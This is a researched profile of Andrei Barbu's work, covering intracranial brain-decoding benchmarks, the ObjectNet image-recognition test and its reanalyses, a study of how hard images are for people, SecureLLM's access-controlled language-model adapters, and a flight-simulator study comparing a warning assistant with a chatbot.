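The standard version uses 12 sessions from six patients, with at most 120 electrodes per patient and 3,500 examples per task, to limit computation. The score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a program ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

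In a test published by Barbu's group, Zahorodnii and colleagues compared two of the group's own models, BrainBERT and Population Transformer, with simple linear classifiers. The best linear classifier used spectrograms after Laplacian re-referencing, which subtracts the activity of neighbouring electrodes to bring out what is local to each one. It scored 0.660 within a session and 0.648 across sessions, compared with 0.586 and 0.581 for BrainBERT and 0.545 and 0.566 for Population Transformer. Across subjects, all the methods scored close to chance, with 0.539 for the linear classifier and 0.522 for BrainBERT.

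Some of the set-up may have favoured the linear method. When the team reduced the number of electrodes, they first kept those from which a linear decoder worked best. Population Transformer was also trained on five-second stretches of activity, while the benchmark supplies one second. *BaRISTA* reproduced Population Transformer's earlier results on the original data segments.

Later scores support the idea that the first comparison understated the model's performance. In *Pretraining for Sample-Efficient Neural Interfaces*, Tang, Spalding and Cogan (2026) list the best published entry for each type of method as of September 2026, along with their own model, MAPA.

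| Method | Within-session | Cross-session | Cross-subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainBERT | 0.626 | 0.633 | 0.547 |
| Population Transformer | 0.670 | 0.663 | 0.575 |
| Small neural network on spectrograms, no pretraining | 0.669 | 0.670 | 0.578 |
| DIVER-1 | 0.678 | – | – |
| MAPA | 0.695 | 0.691 | 0.608 |

Population Transformer now scores higher than the original linear classifier, but a small network with no pretraining still matches or beats it. *DIVER-1* (2025) describes a model pretrained on 352,000 channel-hours of recordings from 37 people (a channel-hour is one hour of signal from one electrode). That model scores only 0.009 higher than the small network. The finding that simple methods are hard to beat therefore held up for about a year.

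MAPA beats them using 27.9 hours of data from seven Brain Treebank patients, far less than DIVER-1 used. Like BrainBERT, it learns by filling in hidden parts of spectrograms. Tang and colleagues also gave it each electrode's brain region and the distances between electrodes on the same probe. Without both pieces of information, it did worse than a linear classifier on the same spectrograms. With them, it needed about 164 labelled examples to match that classifier's cross-subject performance with 3,500. This could spare new patients a lot of calibration, although a score of 0.608 is still much closer to guessing than to reliable decoding.

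Neuroprobe can also be used to study the brain. Zahorodnii and colleagues trained a separate decoder on each electrode to map where each kind of information was available. Speech and sentence onsets were easiest to decode in the upper part of the temporal lobe, near the areas that process sound, and movement in the picture was easiest to decode at the back of the brain. They also used 250-millisecond windows to track when each feature was easiest to decode. Pitch peaked about an eighth of a second after a word began, volume at three eighths and the position of the word's grammatical head at five eighths. The windows are coarse, and the team warns that better decoders might change the order.

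They could also detect the start of a sentence a quarter of a second before it happened, slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.55. They take this as a hint that the brain predicts what is coming. But the task compares sentence openings with moments when nobody is speaking. Films often show a person's face before they speak, or cut from one speaker to another, so the decoder may have picked up the brain's response to those cues instead.

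## What has he shown and said about the weaknesses of AI systems?

In the 2014 brain-scan study, Barbu and his co-authors suspected that vision researchers had tuned their methods to a few familiar datasets. ObjectNet tested a similar suspicion on photographs of household objects. His later projects looked at how hard people find test images, how language models could handle confidential data, and what happens when a chatbot advises a pilot.

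### Why web photographs make an easy test

ImageNet, the standard collection for image recognition, consists of photographs from Flickr and other websites. People post pictures they want others to see, so a chair usually stands upright, faces the camera and is in a room where chairs belong. A program can exploit such patterns. If plates nearly always appear in kitchens, for example, it can use the kitchen to help identify a plate. In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) compared this to a badly controlled experiment, in which subjects get the right answer for the wrong reason.

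An ordinary test doesn't expose the problem, because the test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs and share the same patterns. The problem appears under distribution shift, when the data a model is used on differ from the data it was trained on.

### How the team built ObjectNet

The researchers paid workers on Mechanical Turk to photograph objects in their homes. Workers picked something they owned from a list of ten kinds of object. An app randomly chose one of four rooms, one of three camera positions and one of 50 rotations for the object. The app nearly always described the object only in words, because a sample picture would have steered people towards typical examples. It then showed the requested pose with an animated box whose faces were labelled, such as the front and top of a chair, and kept the box on the phone's screen as a guide. Workers could match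 the pose to within about 20 degrees.

The team kept 50,000 of the 95,824 photographs that 5,982 workers sent in. Many people had photographed a picture on a screen because they didn't have the object. The final set has 313 object classes, with about 160 photographs each, and 113 of the classes are also in ImageNet. The set has its own biases, since it contains only indoor objects that a person can safely move, and some objects are much more likely than others to be in someone's hand.

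ObjectNet has no training set. Researchers usually split one collection into training and test sets, which can leave similarities between the two that a large model can use but a person would never notice. ObjectNet's licence also forbids tuning a model on its images. Each photograph has a one-pixel red border so that anyone can check whether it has ended up in a training set. Testers remove the border before using the image.

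### The results in 2019

The team tested six recognition models dating from 2012 to 2018, all trained on ImageNet. On the 113 classes the two datasets share, the models' accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. MIT News reported in *This object-recognition dataset stumped the world’s best computer vision models* (December 2019) that accuracy fell from as high as 97% to between 50% and 55%. Those figures probably count an answer as correct if the right name is among a model's five best guesses. ResNet-152, a well-known model, was right on its first guess only 29% of the time. In a preliminary test, seven people scored about 95%.

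Barbu and colleagues attributed most of the drop to the random rooms, poses and angles. For ResNet-152, they found differences of 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 20 between rotations and 15 between camera positions. These figures are too high because the researchers ranked the conditions separately for each class before averaging. An average class has only about 40 photographs per room, so the best room would score roughly ten points above the worst by chance alone.

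Their retraining experiment is better evidence. They made a one-time exception to their own rule and retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some ObjectNet photographs. Using eight per class raised accuracy on the shared classes from 29% to 39%, whereas the same number of images had typically added about 37 points on 11 other datasets. If unfamiliar cameras or homes had been the problem, the model should have adapted faster. Still, MIT News was wrong to call the improvement slight, since 64 photographs per class raised accuracy to 50%.

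### Borji's reanalysis

Ali Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that the test mixed up two tasks. The models had learned to name the main object in a picture, but an ObjectNet photograph may show several objects and has only one label, so a model that correctly names the table under a banana gets no credit. Borji drew a box around the labelled object in each of the 18,574 photographs in the shared classes and ran six models on the boxes alone.

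In Borji's runs, accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher on the boxes than on the whole photographs. But ObjectNet's code wasn't yet available, and Borji's whole-photograph scores were lower than the published ones. Accuracy on the boxes was about 10 to 15 points above the published scores, which closes roughly a quarter to a third of the gap. Borji estimated that even a 30-point gain would leave accuracy on ObjectNet at least 15 points below accuracy on ImageNet.

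The objection is a good one. The headline figure overstated how badly the models recognised objects, but the objection doesn't overturn the result. Borji found some wrong labels and some objects that people could hardly identify, but agreed that the models did far worse on ObjectNet. In a follow-up, *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), Borji suggested that the drop could be due merely to the models having trained on individual objects. That is hard to reconcile with the gap that remained in 2020 after the boxes had isolated the objects.

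### How recent models score

The 2019 gap has since closed. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes three models from Meta, differing mainly in size, that learned from 5.4 billion captioned images and 22 million videos. They compare a picture with the names of the possible classes and pick the closest match, so they can take both tests without training on either dataset.

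| Perception Encoder version | ObjectNet, 113 shared classes | ObjectNet, all 313 classes | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 71.9% | 58.3% | 78.4% |
| Medium | 84.7% | 74.3% | 83.5% |
| Large | 88.2% | 79.0% | 85.4% |

The large version does better on the shared ObjectNet classes than on ImageNet. The comparison slightly favors ObjectNet, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and errors are more likely with more names to choose from. The same model's score fell nine points when the number of classes rose from 113 to 313. Even so, any remaining gap is far smaller than the old one of 40 points.

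Other recent models have had similar results on ObjectNet. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a model that learned from images without captions, came close to Perception Encoder and beat its predecessor by 13 points. The image-processing part of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL scored 81.0%, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Researchers still use ObjectNet to check robustness, for example in *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026).

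Barbu and colleagues identified a real weakness but were less right about how to fix it. They thought the next big improvement might come from new architectures that dealt directly with viewpoint, rotation and background, and Katz warned of diminishing returns from more data. Architectures changed, but much of the progress came from huge collections of images and better training. Bolya and colleagues gained 2.4 points on ObjectNet just by cropping and flipping the training images and varying their brightness and colour.

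Distribution shift may still be a problem on harder visual tasks. *AdaLoop* (2026) gives scores on 24 kinds of visual puzzle, such as jigsaws and paper folding, each in a standard version and a version meant to differ from the training data. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 92.6% on the standard version and 80.6% on the other, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3% and 48.7%. Neither model had trained specifically on these puzzles, so their scores may have dropped only because the second version is harder.

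### How hard are the images for people?

ObjectNet controlled for the usual angles and settings in which objects are photographed, but it did not measure how difficult each picture was. *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (2023) proposed such a measure, the minimum viewing time, which is the shortest time a picture must be on screen for most people to name the object in it. David Mayo, Jesse Cummings and Xinyu Lin led the study, and Barbu was the last of six authors.

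The team took 2,500 images from ImageNet and 2,500 from ObjectNet, covering 50 classes that the two datasets share, and cropped each one around the object. Participants saw an image for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for ten seconds. A scrambled pattern followed immediately, to stop the brain from processing the image further. They then chose from 50 names, with no time limit, so a random guess would be right 2% of the time. Seven people saw each image at each duration. The experiment involved 2,647 online workers, and after dropping 229 faulty images, the researchers had 200,382 judgments of the remaining 4,771.

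Most of the images were easy. Models get nearly 90% of their score on these datasets from images that people recognise quickly. A model can therefore score well despite a serious weakness. If 90% of a test is easy, a model that gets 95% of the easy images right and only 40% of the hard ones still scores 89.5%. ObjectNet was about as easy for people as ImageNet, even though the models of 2019 had done much worse on it. Its random poses and rooms had removed the models' shortcuts without making the objects much harder for people to recognise.

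Most models did much worse on the hard images, but people given ten seconds did not, and twelve volunteers in the laboratory were almost always right. The gap between the models' ImageNet and ObjectNet scores also widened as the images got harder, while people showed no gap. In most model families, the larger versions narrowed this gap on easy images but hardly at all on hard ones. The exception was CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with captions, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Perception Encoder uses the same basic training method, so its high ObjectNet scores are consistent with CLIP's result, though the study predates it.

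The team also looked for signs of difficulty inside a neural network. The network learned hard images later in training, reached its final answer on them in later layers, and misclassified them after smaller changes to the picture. A classifier using all three measures sorted images into short, medium and long viewing times with only 47.7% accuracy, and what makes an image hard is still mostly unexplained.

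Seven viewers per duration is a small number for judging any single image, and ordinary monitors don't display a 17-millisecond flash reliably. In the laboratory, on a fast monitor, accuracy at that duration was half what it was online. These problems matter less for the overall distribution. Cropping is a bigger limitation because viewers don't have to find the object in a cluttered room. In *Image recognition accuracy*, Gordon (2024) quoted Simon Kornblith of Anthropic, who had no part in the study, as saying that the hard images were much harder for computers too, but that the best systems were only a bit worse than people.

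Barbu says on his website that 90% of images in current popular datasets are easy for people. This claim is broader than the study's result, which covered two datasets and 50 kinds of household object. It may well hold for other datasets, and Mayo and colleagues say that checking a new one costs only a few hundred dollars.

### Confidential data and cockpit advice

Two later projects deal with language models used where a mistake or a leak could be serious. Christian Arnold, a US Space Force officer at MIT, was a joint lead author of both, and Barbu was the last author.

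In *SecureLLM*, Alabdulkareem, Arnold and colleagues (2024) address the risk that a user may be able to get a language model to reveal its training data. They train a separate add-on for each silo (a store of data with its own access rules) and load only the add-ons that the user has permission for. This guarantees that no prompt can extract data from a closed silo, because the model the user has access to was never trained on it. Twenty silos need 20 add-ons, whereas training a separate model for every combination of silos would require more than a million models. To combine add-ons, the program runs each one separately and takes the highest score that any of them gives to each possible next word.

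The team tested this on Llama-2-7B, a small model even then, by having it translate questions into database queries across three silos. They counted the edits needed to correct each query, relative to its length, so 0 is perfect. SecureLLM averaged 0.21, against 0.35 for an insecure model trained on all three silos and 0.78 for the best earlier way of combining add-ons. On reworded questions, the insecure model did slightly better, with 0.28 against SecureLLM's 0.30. But a query that needs few edits can still fail. The insecure model got almost none of the questions that spanned silos exactly right, and the researchers give no such accuracy figure for SecureLLM. The guarantee also depends on the permission system being sound, and it doesn't prevent invented answers or leaks by authorised users. Alabdulkareem and colleagues warn that language models able to work with secret data could make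 mass surveillance easier.

In the second project, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *A Pilot Study*, put 23 pilots in a flight simulator and recreated the conditions of fatal mountain accidents. One group had LISA, an assistant that gave short, unprompted warnings based on past accident reports. The other could ask questions of Claude 3 Opus, a general language model with access to aviation documents. In the first flight, the engine was losing power and the only safe choice was to stay on the ground. Everyone in the Claude group took off and crashed, while 80% of the LISA group avoided the accident. In the second flight, the engine worked but the take-off was difficult. All the LISA pilots got over the mountains, compared with 36% of the Claude group.

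Only two of the eleven pilots in the Claude group consulted it on the second flight. Both got wrong advice about the wing flaps and crashed. The advice matched a mistake that most pilots were already inclined to make, so it probably removed a doubt that could have helped them. The study had no unassisted group, so it can't show that pilots with the chatbot crashed more often than they would have alone. It does make a good case for short, timely warnings over a chatbot that waits for questions, although LISA differed from Claude in its specialised design as well as its timing. Arnold and colleagues end by cautioning policymakers that an often helpful system may still be unfit for high-stress situations.

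### Public statements

Barbu's best-documented public comments date from the release of ObjectNet, when he told MIT News in December 2019 that to know how algorithms will perform in the real world, people should test them on "images that are unbiased and that they’ve never seen before". Finding images that models haven't seen has become harder now that they learn from billions of web images. ObjectNet's images have a red border to help identify them, but it only helps people who can search the training data.

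He was blunter in Axios' *An obstacle course to make AI better*, published on 7 December 2019: "We’re not intentionally mean to computer systems and we should start doing that". ObjectNet does this without trick pictures, by removing only the clues that models had been relying on. Most of its photographs show a centred object with little or nothing in front of it, and Barbu and colleagues deliberately made them easier than ImageNet in those respects.

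On his undated website, Barbu calls social interactions a blind spot for AI and machine learning. He argues that almost everything people do is social, yet the field has almost no social benchmarks and almost no mathematical models of what social interactions are. Game theory has modelled cooperation and conflict for decades, so the claim about models is too strong if it includes that work. It is more reasonable if it refers only to models that let a machine recognise help or hindrance from behaviour, which his group's Social MDPs are meant to do.

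The papers, interviews and web pages consulted contain no statement by Barbu on AI alignment, catastrophic risk or regulation, apart from the pilot study's caution to policymakers. They also contain no open letter on these subjects signed by him.
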